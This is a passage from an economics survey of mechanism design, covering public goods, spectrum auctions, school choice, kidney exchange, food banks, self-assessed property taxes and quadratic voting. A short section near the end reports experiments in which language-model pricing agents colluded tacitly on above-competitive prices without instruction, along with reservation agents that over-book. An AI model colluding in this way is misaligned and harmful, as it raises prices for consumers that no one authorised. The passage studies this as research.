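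In one mechanism, the designer first describes a very large economy, specifying the proportion of each type of person and the resources per head, and finds a fair and efficient assignment for it. That assignment determines how much weight each type gets when the mechanism chooses a lottery for the real group. The lottery is always efficient given what people report. People can gain little by misreporting if the group is large and the reports roughly match the designer's description. This guarantee holds for the actual reports, whereas Azevedo and Budish's holds only on average. However, the designer must know in advance roughly what people want. A college with years of records might know this, but a government assigning a new resource would not.

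### Public goods and the right to refuse

With a public good, a person's lack of influence becomes a problem. Suppose a town is considering a flood barrier that costs 0.2 per resident. Each resident's value for it is private and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average is 0.5, so in a large town everyone knows the barrier is worth building. But anyone may refuse the plan, so it must leave nobody worse off.

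1. The town cannot charge a resident who values the barrier at 0, because she would refuse.
2. Any other resident can also claim a value of 0. In a large town, one report almost never decides whether the barrier goes up, so she would enjoy it just the same.
3. To keep her honest, the town must therefore leave her almost her entire value as a rent. These rents average 0.5 per head, which is everything the barrier is worth, so the revenue tends to zero.

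The town can raise money only if its decision to build depends on the reports, so it must refuse to build unless they are unusually high. If a is the average value in the cases where the town builds, it can collect at most 2a − 1 per head in those cases. To collect 0.2, it needs a to be 0.6. Averages vary more in small groups, so a town of ten can build the barrier about a third of the time, while a town of 100 can build it less than once in 1,000 times.

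Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, and Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved general versions of this result. In Rob's setting, a polluting plant must compensate its neighbours, who have reason to exaggerate the harm. Mailath and Postlewaite studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. They showed that the probability of an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the number of people grows, and gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is efficient. These theorems rule out efficient bargaining in large groups whose members' private values are independent of one another, even if bargaining costs little. Economists had hoped, following Ronald Coase, that low bargaining costs would be enough.

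The independence matters because a large group can reach the efficient decision if people's values tend to move together, as Pesendorfer (1998) found in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*. In the simplest version of his scheme, though, a polluting plant compensates the neighbours it harms only if every one of them reports harm. That would almost never happen in a large town, so the payment would have to be enormous, and few people would accept such a gamble as compensation for smoke.

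The theorems also assume that the total cost rises with the population. But a weather forecast costs about the same for one million people as for ten million. With a fixed cost like this, each person's share shrinks like 1/n, while under a suitable rule the chance that one report is decisive shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n. Norman (2002) explains in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* that people will then pay their tiny share for the chance to be decisive.

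### Charging for entry

A town can keep residents who don't pay out of a swimming pool, whereas a flood barrier protects everyone who lives behind it. Suppose a pool has the same cost and the same spread of values as the barrier. At a fee of f, a fraction 1 − f of residents pay, so the revenue per head is f(1 − f), which reaches 0.2 when the fee is about 0.28.

About 28 per cent of residents then stay out, although letting them in would cost nothing if the pool has room. These residents value the pool least, so the loss is modest. The pool yields a net gain of about 0.26 per resident, compared with 0.30 if everyone could use it. Norman proved that in a large population, no scheme with voluntary payment and a balanced budget can do noticeably better than a fixed fee. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, since a resident only has to decide whether the pool is worth the fee.

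A fee can raise at most 0.25 per head, at a price of 0.5. A pool that cost 0.3 per head would still be worth building, but a large town could almost never fund it through a fee. A private owner seeking profit would charge 0.5 even when the cost is only 0.2 and turn away half the town.

### Compulsory payment

A government can fund the barrier by taxing every resident 0.2, including the fifth of them who value it at less than that. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, point out that getting honest reports is then almost trivial, because nobody gains by lying if their report affects neither their tax nor the decision. The government can ask everyone what the barrier is worth to them, build it if the average exceeds 0.2, and split the cost equally. But it must be able to collect from people the plan makes worse off, and the rule does not make officials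 count the reports honestly or spend the money on the barrier.

Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, considers a population whose average value is uncertain, so the government needs people's reports. The scheme of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet can be extended to this case, but it still relies on knowing people's beliefs. Hellwig proved that without that knowledge, no rule that treats people alike can both decide efficiently and balance the budget exactly. But the imbalance can be small in a large population, because few people are decisive and the VCG rule therefore collects very little money that would have to be thrown away.

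Groups can still gain by misreporting together. In Bierbrauer and Hellwig's example, a public good costs 4 per head, and 30 per cent of people value it at 10. If half of the population values it at 3 and the remaining 20 per cent at 0, the average value is 4.5, so the government should provide it. But everyone who values it at 3 would pay 4 and lose 1. If they all report 0, the reported average falls to 3 and the government drops the project. Unlike members of a price-fixing cartel, who are each tempted to cheat on the others, members of this group gain nothing by reporting truthfully, because no single report changes the decision.

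Bierbrauer and Hellwig proved that if a rule must resist such groups, treat people alike and work whatever people believe about each other, it can only count votes, not take account of how strongly people feel. They also assume that higher values never lead to less of the good. Schemes that do measure strength of feeling, such as quadratic funding, must give up one of these properties. In the example, 30 per cent vote in favour whether the share of people with a value of 3 is a half or a fifth, although the project is worth its cost only in the first case.

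### Asking for volunteers

Some shared goals need people's effort more than their money. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that can neither pay their members nor force them to act. Suppose a community event needs three helpers from a group of ten and is worth 0.5 to each member. Each member has a private cost of helping between 0 and 1. Drawing three names at random seems acceptable to everyone beforehand, since even a member with a cost of 1 has an expected cost of only 0.3, which is less than the event is worth to her. But a member with a cost of 0.7 whose name is drawn would rather stay at home, because helping would cost her more than the event is worth to her.

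Asking first who is willing works better. If fewer than three people are, the organizer cancels the event and nobody wastes an afternoon. Otherwise, the organizer draws three of the volunteers. Each knows that exactly two others are coming and that the event will fail without her, so she turns up if her cost is below 0.5.

Battaglini and Palfrey proved that in large groups this is close to the best that an organizer without money or force can do. Success depends on how quickly the number of helpers needed rises with the size of the group, n. If it rises more slowly than n^(2/3), so that a thousandfold larger group needs less than a hundred times as many helpers, success becomes almost certain, even with no organizer. If the number needed rises faster than n^(2/3), the chance of success falls to zero even with the best organizer.

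In the second case, a group without an organizer has no chance of succeeding beyond a certain size, while an organized group's chance declines slowly and can remain useful with thousands of members. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that in countries with tens of millions of people, a government needs the power to compel.

### Combining rules

A society needs many rules at once, and rules that work separately can fail together. Consider two rules under which each person does best by telling the truth. Truth-telling remains the best choice when the rules are combined if a person's total gain is the sum of the gains from each, and if nothing the person does under one rule affects the other. Neither condition can be relied on in practice.

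Suppose a farmer values a field and the water to irrigate it at 10 together but at nothing separately. The government sells each in its own second-price auction. A bidder who wanted only the field would do best to bid its value, but the farmer has no separate value to bid for either. If he bids 5 for each, and the highest rival bids are 1 for the field and 6 for the water, he pays 1 for a field he cannot use. He doesn't get the pair, even though he values it at 10 and his rivals would pay only 7. If thousands of similar fields and water rights were for sale, he could predict both prices, and this problem would shrink.

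Having more participants doesn't help when several rules rely on the same report. Suppose a person who hides $1,000 of income saves $200 in tax but can expect to pay $250 in fines, so people file honest returns. A housing office notices that the returns are reliable and starts using them to set rents, charging tenants $100 less for every $1,000 less they declare. Hiding $1,000 now saves a tenant $300, while the expected fine is still $250. Tenants stop filing honest returns even though the tax office has not changed its rules, and both offices end up relying on false figures.

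*A complexity perspective on institutional design* argues that designers must foresee the combined effects of people's behaviour, and that this gets harder as the parts of a society become more interdependent. In principle, a single designer could avoid the farmer's problem by applying the VCG rule to every decision at once. But people would have to report a value for every combination of decisions, and thirty yes-or-no decisions have more than a billion combinations. Groups could also still gain by lying together, as Ana and Ben did over the streetlight, and could trade favours across all thirty decisions.

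## Auctions, matching systems and other designed markets in use

Designing one market at a time avoids much of this complexity. Since the 1990s, economists have helped design rules for selling radio frequencies, assigning school places, swapping kidneys and sharing out donated food. These markets have run long enough to show what the rules can achieve and how people get around them.

### Selling the airwaves

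The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and television in the United States, used to hand out mobile telephone licences by lottery. Winners could resell them, so speculators submitted hundreds of thousands of applications, and telephone companies had to buy licences from the winners. Congress allowed auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide licences for $617 million, according to the FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions*.

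In the FCC's usual auction format, firms bid in rounds for any of the licences on sale. Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bids on any of them. The highest bidder on each licence then pays its bid. A firm that needs several licences together can watch the prices and switch to a cheaper group, so it is less likely to win only some of the licences it needs.

In the early auctions, the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name, which gave rivals a way to communicate. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied a sale of 1,479 licences in 1996–97. Two firms, USWest and McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. USWest then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading with $287,000. McLeod could apparently tell from the last three digits why it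 was being outbid. It paid $58,000 more to get Waterloo back, and bid for Rochester again. USWest made another bid ending in 378, for Marshalltown, Iowa, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum. On the licences open to firms of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. The evidence that signalling caused this gap is circumstantial, because prices were not appreciably lower on the licences where signals appeared. Cramton and Schwartz suspected that the threat of retaliation kept prices down on other licences. The FCC later made bidders choose from a short menu of increments, so they could no longer use the digits of their bids to send messages.

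Another trick involved false identities. The FCC gives small businesses a discount, and in the auction of 2014–15 two new companies with almost no revenue won 43.5 per cent of the licences, bidding a total of $13.3 billion. They claimed discounts of about $3.3 billion. The satellite television company DISH held 85 per cent of each, financed about 98 per cent of their winning bids and coordinated its bidding with theirs. The FCC decided that DISH controlled both companies, so it refused them the discounts. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Millett, 2022).

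The two companies had meanwhile defaulted on some of their licences. In June 2026 the FCC resold 200 licences left over from that auction, many of them DISH's, for more than $3.5 billion (Winslow, 2026, *FCC Raises $3.5 Billion in AWS-3 Wireless Auction*). The FCC enforced its rules, but these frequencies lay unused for more than a decade.

### Buying channels back from television stations

By 2010, mobile phones needed more spectrum, and only about a tenth of American households with a television still used an aerial. The FCC therefore ran an "incentive auction" in 2016–17, in which it bought licences from television stations and sold the frequencies to phone companies. It set a target for how much spectrum to clear, found out what the stations would accept, and then took bids from the phone companies. If the bids didn't cover the cost, it lowered the target and tried again.

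| Spectrum to clear (MHz) | Stations' price ($ billion) | Phone companies' bids ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| 114 | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| 108 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| 84 | 10.1 | 19.6 |

On the buying side, the FCC offered each station a high price and then lowered it round by round. A station that dropped out stayed on the air, and the FCC had to find it a channel that didn't interfere with its neighbours. Once there was no room left for a station, its price stopped falling and the FCC bought it. Working out which stations would still fit was so hard that the FCC sometimes had to pause the auction until its computers finished.

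An owner with one station does best by staying in the auction until the price falls to what the station is worth. In *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, Milgrom and Segal proved that auctions of this type resist collusion and are obviously strategy-proof, a strict standard that rising-price auctions also meet. But the proof assumes "single-minded" bidders, which here means owners with one station each, and many owners had several.

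Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) show in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* what an owner of more than one station can do. Suppose only one of three stations can stay on the air. Firm 1 owns stations worth 100 and 300, firm 2 owns one worth 500, and the price starts at 900.

1. If both firms bid honestly, firm 2 drops out at 500 and its station takes the channel. The FCC buys the other two for 500 each, and firm 1 gains 600.
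2. If firm 1 instead withdraws its 300 station at the start, that station takes the channel. The FCC has to buy the other two for 900 each, and firm 1 gains 800 from the one station it sells.

The FCC pays 1,800 instead of 1,000 for the same amount of spectrum. Some value is also lost, because the surviving station is worth 300 instead of 500.

To measure the effect, Doraszelski and colleagues estimated what each station was worth and simulated the auction with and without withholding. Withholding raised payments to stations by 13.5 per cent at the final target of 84 MHz and by 42.4 per cent at the original target of 126 MHz. The simulations assume that every eligible station took part, though fewer than half did. After relaxing this assumption as far as they could, Doraszelski and colleagues concluded that their figures probably understate the effect.

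Some owners' behavior fits the theory. Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction* describes three private equity firms that bought 48 stations before the auction. They sold 19 to the FCC, generally at a substantial profit, and sold another 26 soon after the auction, generally at a loss. If they had only been speculating on a high price, they would have had little reason to keep so many stations out of the auction.

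Doraszelski and colleagues propose that an owner who withdraws a station should also have to withdraw any others it owns that matter more to the FCC's plans. In their simulations, this rule removes 71 to 89 per cent of the extra cost. They still call the auction a triumph of market design, since it moved 84 MHz of spectrum to a more valuable use without forcing anyone to sell and left more than $7 billion for the Treasury.

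### School places in Boston

Boston assigns places at its public schools without charging for them. Until 2005, families ranked up to five schools. Each school had a fixed priority order, which favoured pupils with a sibling there and, for half of the seats, those living within walking distance. Lottery numbers broke ties. The city granted as many first choices as it could, then turned to second choices, and so on.

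Suppose three schools have one seat each. The Diaz family wants school A and has top priority there. The Evans family prefers A, then B, then C, and has top priority at B. The Flynn family prefers B, then A, then C. If they all rank the schools honestly, the Diaz child gets A and the Flynn child gets B in the first step. B is already full when the rule reaches the Evans family's second choice, so their child goes to C. The Evans child would have got B if the family had ranked it first.

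Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found that many parents understood this. One parents' group advised its members to pair a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. The Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school with 50 places, was the first choice of 151 families and the second choice of only 45. The city's own guide suggested choosing less popular schools to improve the chance of getting a first choice. Between 77 and 86 per cent of applicants got the school they listed first, but this made the system look better than it was, because many families put first a school they thought they could get.

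Other families made the clear mistake of listing as their top two choices schools that each had more first-choice applicants than seats. In 2001–02, 2,910 of 15,135 applicants did this. Their second choice was wasted, because that school would always fill up in the first step. Of these applicants, 782 got no place, and 63 of those would have got one just by crossing out the second school. Sixty-three is a small number, but it covers only one kind of mistake.

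In July 2005 the city voted to replace the rule with deferred acceptance, in which schools hold places provisionally until the process ends. When school A turns the Evans child away, the family's application goes to B, which takes the child and releases the Flynn child, who has lower priority. The Evans family loses nothing by listing A first, and ranking schools honestly is now a dominant strategy for every family. A family can still move house to gain priority at a school, because the rule takes addresses as given.

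Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues argued that the change was fair to parents who don't know how to play the system, which helped persuade the city. However, the Flynns were honest under both rules and got B under the old one and C under the new one. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, proved that in large school systems many honest families can be better off under the old rule and many others under the new one. The new rule does guarantee that no family has to guess what others will do.

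### Kidneys

Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but is not a medical match. American law forbids payment for organs, but two such patients can swap donors. In 2004, Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed a way to organize swaps using a version of top trading cycles, and the New England Program for Kidney Exchange grew out of their proposal. Hospitals submit medical details of patients and donors, and a computer searches for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, usually with extra weight for patients who are hard to match.

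No contract can oblige a donor to go through with an operation. Surgeons therefore perform the operations in a two-way swap at the same time, so that nobody can back out after their relative has received a kidney. Longer chains start with a donor who has no particular patient in mind. Each patient in the chain receives a kidney before their own relative gives one, so if someone breaks a promise, the next pair still has a kidney to offer.

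Kidney exchanges were producing roughly 800 transplants a year in the United States by the 2010s. Patients can hardly lie about blood tests, but hospitals can choose which patient-donor pairs to enter. Suppose hospital 1 has two pairs who could swap with each other. Each could also swap with a different pair at hospital 2 that has no other match. If hospital 1 enters both of its pairs, all four patients get kidneys, but if it arranges its own swap, only two do. Hospital 1's patients are equally well off either way, and an internal swap saves the hospital fees and paperwork.

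Itai Ashlagi and Roth (2014) reported that hospitals were already arranging easy kidney matches themselves and sending the hard ones to exchanges. They proved that in a large exchange, guaranteeing each hospital as many transplants as it could arrange alone would reduce the total only slightly. But that guarantee doesn't compensate hospitals for fees and paperwork. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019), by Nikhil Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, found that hospitals arranged most exchange transplants themselves, and estimated that fixing the problem could raise the total by 30 to 63 per cent. One remedy is to credit hospitals for the pairs they contribute, so that sending in an easy match improves the chances of their harder-to-match patients. Another is to make participation compulsory.

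### Food banks

The charity Feeding America distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks. Before 2005, it offered each truckload, whatever the contents, to the food bank at the front of a queue, which had a few hours to accept or refuse it. The head office knew roughly how many poor people each food bank served, but not what food each one already had, so it could offer potatoes to a food bank that had plenty of them.

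The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the replacement, described it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Each food bank receives "shares", an internal currency, according to the need in its area. It uses them to make sealed bids for truckloads in auctions held twice a day, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Every night Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again according to need. It also gives small food banks credit and allows negative prices, so a food bank can earn shares by taking something nobody wants.

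With 200 food banks, each gets back so little of what the others spend that it has hardly any reason to try to push up their payments. In the streetlight example, by contrast, handing back Ana's payment would have given Ben a reason to lie. Food banks still have a reason to bid less than a load is worth to them, because winners pay their own bids. Feeding America accepted this, and food banks that bid every week can learn roughly what a load of cereal costs.

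In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast found that small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition, although several directors had feared that the large food banks would outbid the small ones. He estimated that the new bidding system raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. He based this estimate on what the food banks chose to bid for, so it measures the food's value to their managers, who may not want exactly what their clients want.

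### Conditions for success

Each of these markets allocates one kind of good, so a participant's report can be short. A family ranks schools without having to say how much housing or health care it would give up for a better one. Feeding America's shares buy only food for food banks, so a manager gains little by hoarding them and a rich donor cannot corner the supply.

The organizers also know who is taking part. DISH's two companies and the investors who bought up stations before the incentive auction caused trouble because they made this unclear. The goals are narrow enough to check, such as more transplants or more cleared spectrum. Finally, courts and agencies outside the mechanism enforce the results. Families accept Boston's assignments because the city runs the schools, and the FCC can fine anyone who broadcasts without a licence. Emission permits need a government to set the cap and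 punish cheats. Kidney exchange has the weakest enforcement of the four, since nobody can make a hospital send in its easy matches.

Much of the work of designing an auction happens before the bidding starts. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, explain that the designers of the FCC's incentive auction also had to settle what rights the broadcasters held and which goods would change hands. If the law had given stations no claim on their channels, the FCC could have taken the spectrum without paying them $10.1 billion, and no auction rule can decide whether they deserved that money.

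### Who pays the designers

The historians Edward Nik-Khah and Philip Mirowski argue that firms with money at stake shaped the auctions they then took part in. Their argument applies the theory of regulatory capture to the people who write the rules. When the FCC was planning its first auctions, telephone companies hired game theorists to propose rules. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, whose format the FCC largely adopted, were working for Pacific Bell. Congress had asked the FCC to put the spectrum to good use and to spread licences among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses. In Nik-Khah and Mirowski's account, the companies' economists steered the discussion towards questions that suited their clients, and the public aims received less weight.

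Defenders of the auctions can reply that the companies wanted different things, so their economists had reason to expose the flaws in each other's proposals. The FCC also had its own adviser, the economist John McMillan, and it changed the rules when bidders abused them. The earlier lotteries were just as open to self-interest. These are good reasons to prefer the auctions to what they replaced. But they are less reassuring about interests that all the bidders shared, such as cheap licences, because none of the bidders' economists had a client who would gain by objecting.

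### Goals that fall short of justice

In *The Normative Gap* (2020), which discusses the Boston reform, the economist Zoë Hitzig raised a different objection, that designers translate a public aim such as fairness into a property they can prove, and then treat the property as the aim. Under deferred acceptance, no child loses a seat to someone with lower priority. This is fair only if the priorities are fair, and a family that could not afford to live near a good school may reasonably think they aren't. The rule also doesn't increase the number of good schools.

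One reply is that an elected school board, rather than the system's designers, should set the priorities. An exact rule can also make it easier to see what a policy does. Boston reserved half of each school's seats for children within walking distance, as a compromise between neighbourhood schools and wider choice. Umut Dur, Scott Kominers, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez found that the reserve was having almost no effect. The computer filled the reserved seats first, giving them to the local children with the best lottery numbers, so the remaining local children did badly in the competition for the open seats. Once people understood this, the city dropped the walking-distance priority.

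This both answers Hitzig's point and supports it. The order in which a computer filled the seats had decided a question the public thought it had settled by compromise. Designers could write broader aims into their rules, as in welfare scoring formulas, but someone would still have to decide how much weight each aim gets.

### When software does the bidding

Most of these systems require little information from people because reporting is tiresome. AI agents, programs that search, negotiate and buy on a person's behalf, could change this. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), named after Ronald Coase, who stressed the importance of transaction costs (the time, effort and money it takes to make a deal), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it much easier to compare offers, negotiate contracts and check identities. Agents could also answer long lists of questions about what their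 users want, which would make practical some designs that now require too much reporting. But easier bargaining does not remove hidden information, and an agent serving its user faithfully would still understate what the flood barrier is worth to her.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, including congestion when agents send huge numbers of offers, and prices that sellers design to confuse the agents. Some problems have appeared in experiments. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, simulated a market and found that buyers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying quickly as from offering something better.

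Agents may also collude without anyone asking them to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language-model agents set prices for competing firms. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, apparently to avoid starting a price war, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. They behaved similarly when bidding in auctions. Laws against price-fixing agreements are hard to apply here because the agents made no agreement. The experiments used earlier models in simple markets, so the effect could be larger or smaller today.

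AI agents can do damage even when each one serves its user well. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine reservation agents that make extra restaurant bookings to be sure of a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in restaurants that are listed as full. A deposit for each booking would discourage this, provided the restaurant could tell who owed it.

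That may become difficult, because software can be copied. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) simulated 16 agents and 16 exact copies of their skills completing 64 tasks under three sets of rules. The rules treated each copy as a new supplier with its own account, as extra capacity belonging to the original owner, or as a successor that shared the original's duties. The work was identical under all three, but the rules changed who owed it and who was paid. The simulation did not test how owners would respond, but if each copy counts as a new participant, an owner has the same opportunity as the importer who registers three firms, and making another copy costs almost nothing.

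## Self-assessed prices and quadratic payments

Each market in the last section allocated one kind of good. The economist Glen Weyl and several co-authors have proposed much broader rules for public votes, the funding of public goods and almost all property. Under each rule, the more people claim something is worth to them, the more they pay.

### Naming a price and having to accept it

A government that taxes property by value has to find out what the property is worth, and owners have an incentive to understate its value. In 1965 the economist Arnold Harberger suggested letting owners declare the value themselves, on condition that they sell to anyone who offers that price.

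Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner took up the idea for a different purpose. In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017), they argue that owners block worthwhile sales by holding out for too much money. Under their scheme, owners regularly declare a price for what they own, pay a percentage of it in tax, and must sell to anyone who will pay it. Posner notes in his summary, *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, that nobody would value their house at one cent, because someone would buy it at that price. Scholars had discussed such rules for decades, but Fennell observes in *Property Attachments* that Posner and Weyl's version is unusually broad and would put everyone's belongings permanently up for sale.

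Suppose an owner values an asset at v, and there is one possible buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The owner declares a price p and pays tp in tax. The buyer takes the asset if he values it above p, which has a probability of 1 − p. The owner's expected gain is

p(1 − p) + vp − tp.

The first term is her average income from a sale, the second is the value of keeping the asset if the buyer doesn't want it, and the third is the tax. Raising p slightly changes the total at a rate of 1 − 2p + v − t. This is zero, and her gain is highest, when

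p = (1 + v − t)/2.

Without a tax, an owner who values the asset at 0.6 therefore declares a price of 0.8, and a buyer who values it at 0.7 does not get it. With a tax rate of 0.4, she declares her true value of 0.6. Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, explain why this rate works. At a price of 0.6, she has a 40 per cent chance of selling, and the tax in effect makes her buy back 40 per cent of the asset from the government at the same price. Because she buys as much as she sells, she gains nothing by raising or lowering the price.

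No single rate leads every owner to declare her true value. At the same rate of 0.4, an owner with a value of 0.2 declares 0.4, while one with a value of 0.9 declares 0.75 and may lose the asset to someone who values it less. The right rate also depends on how often buyers appear. If the chance of a buyer is only 50 per cent, the owner with a value of 0.6 declares just 0.4, because she is less likely to have to sell. Owners therefore gain by discouraging buyers, for example by letting a house look worse than it is.

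The tax also weakens the incentive to invest. Suppose a repair costs $70 and makes a building worth $100 more to anyone who owns it. With a tax rate of 0.4, the owner pays $40 more in tax after raising her price to match, so she keeps only $60 of the benefit and doesn't make the repair. A lower rate, such as 0.2, is a compromise. The owner with a value of 0.6 then declares 0.7, which recovers three-quarters of the gains from trade she would block without a tax, and she makes the repair.

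Weyl and Zhang recommend setting the annual tax rate at about half the rate at which similar assets change hands. In their simulations, a tax of 2.5 per cent a year was close to the best rate and raised the value people got from assets by about 4 per cent. Posner and Weyl suggest 5 to 10 per cent a year for most assets. The gap between these figures shows how much the best rate depends on estimates of how owners would respond.

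### Homes, farms and racehorses

Critics object most to the forced sale of homes. A review published by the libertarian Cato Institute calls this part of Posner and Weyl's plan in *Radical Markets* (2018) "horrific". It also argues that the monopoly problem is small, because most houses have close substitutes, and shares and cars have even closer ones.

Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) points to the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. Suppose a house would sell for $300,000, but the family living there wouldn't leave for less than $500,000. The Cato review gives the tax rate in the book's plan as 7 per cent a year, so the family would pay $35,000 a year if they honestly declared $500,000. They could lower the tax to $21,000 by declaring the market price, but a stranger could then make them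 move by paying that price.

Owners who need several things together have a similar problem. The farmer in an earlier section, whose field and water are worth 10 to him only as a pair, would lose 10 if he had to sell either. To protect himself he must declare 10 for each and pay tax on 20. He could register them as a single item, but then nobody could buy only the water, even if they had a better use for it.

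Governments have tried parts of the scheme. Weyl and Zhang note that similar systems existed in ancient Rome. The largest recent trial they knew of was in Taiwan, based on a proposal by Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China. Only the government could force a sale there, so owners who doubted it would buy had reason to declare low prices. For centuries, Denmark taxed ships passing through the Øresund strait on the cargo value their captains declared, and the king could buy the cargo at that value. In a "claiming race", owners enter horses at a stated price, and other owners may buy them at that price. These examples mostly involve things that people hold for profit. No government has applied the full scheme to all the property in a country, so nobody knows how families and firms would cope with it.

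Weyl's later paper with Zhang, *Depreciating Licenses* (2022), applies the idea more modestly, to government licences for radio spectrum, fishing and mining. This threatens no one's home, and the government already owns what it is selling. A long licence encourages the holder to invest but can leave the resource with the wrong firm, while shortening it reduces that risk but discourages investment. Under a depreciating licence, the holder keeps most of the right from one period to the next and has to buy back the rest.

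### Votes that cost their square

When a decision affects everyone, a majority vote doesn't account for how much each person cares. To address this, Weyl proposed quadratic voting, in which people buy votes for or against a proposal and n votes cost n² dollars. Two votes cost $4, and ten cost $100.

Each extra vote costs a person about twice the number of votes she has already bought. She keeps buying until that cost equals the extra vote's value to her, which is her stake in the result multiplied by the chance that one vote decides it. If this chance is the same for everyone, a person with three times the stake buys three times as many votes, so the side with more at stake in total wins.

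Only quadratic pricing leads people to buy votes in proportion to their stake. If every vote cost the same, those who cared most would keep buying and everyone else would buy none. If n votes cost n³, someone with four times the stake would buy only twice as many votes.

In Bierbrauer and Hellwig's example from an earlier section, 30 per cent of people gain 6 each after paying for the project, half lose 1 and the other 20 per cent lose 4. A majority vote would reject the project by 70 to 30, although it is worth its cost. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. For every 100 people, the votes are therefore proportional to 30 × 6 = 180 in favour and 50 × 1 + 20 × 4 = 130 against, so the project goes ahead. But if the people who stand to lose 1 agree to buy slightly more than twice as many votes each, the opponents win.

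Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, proved that the waste from wrong decisions tends to zero as the number of voters grows. They assumed that voters act independently, and that each knows their own stake and how stakes are spread across the population, but not any other individual's stake. They measured stakes in money, so a rich person's mild preference can outweigh a poor person's strong one.

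The proof is harder than the simple argument because the chance of being decisive differs slightly from person to person.

1. In a large population, each ordinary voter buys only a tiny fraction of a vote, and the total settles at a modest lead for "yes".
2. If the lead were very small, many opponents would each find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the result alone.
3. Supporters therefore buy enough to deter all but the most extreme opponents.
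4. The chance that the population contains even one person that extreme shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters.

This result is hard to apply to a national vote because the payments would be so small. With a million voters, a typical person in the model would spend far less than a cent, so her financial stake gives her almost no reason to take part. Anyone who spent a dollar just to make a point would have more influence than thousands of people behaving as the theory predicts.

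Most real uses have replaced money with tokens. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank spending bills, with 100 tokens for each legislator. Tokens remove the advantage of wealth, but a legislator who cares intensely about every bill has the same 100 tokens as one who barely cares about any, so the votes show only which bills each prefers to others. Legislators also have a reason not to spend tokens on a bill that will win anyway. According to *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024), the case for the quadratic price depends on voters agreeing about the chance that an extra vote will change the result. Legislators ranking dozens of bills may well disagree about that chance.

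Pairs of voters can also trade favours. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers Optimism, a blockchain network that gives grants for work already done. Suppose two voters have 100 tokens each and favour different projects. If they spend everything on their own favourites, each project gets 10 votes. If they both split their tokens equally between the two projects, each project gets about 7 votes from each voter, or 14 in total, which raises both voters' influence by a factor of √2.

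One person can get more votes by splitting tokens among many accounts. A hundred tokens buy 10 votes from one account, but 100 votes from a hundred accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculated the effect on five cryptocurrency projects whose token holders vote on decisions. For Uniswap, a currency exchange, an attacker could match the voting power of all the honest voters with about $75,000 spread over many accounts, roughly 1/4,000 of the amount needed if each token carried one vote. For the other four projects, quadratic voting made the attack between 1,172 and 3,006 times cheaper.

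A fee for each account does not solve the problem. If an account costs $1 to open, the attacker's best plan is to put $1 in each. With $10,000 she can fill 5,000 accounts and cast 5,000 votes, while an honest voter who puts $10,000 in one account gets 100 votes. The square root was supposed to limit the power of large holders, but an attacker can avoid that limit by splitting her money among many accounts.

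### Rewarding many small gifts

Quadratic voting needs someone to decide what is on the ballot. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) presents a rule under which anyone can propose a project. Under this rule, now usually called quadratic funding, people give money to projects they like, and each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts.

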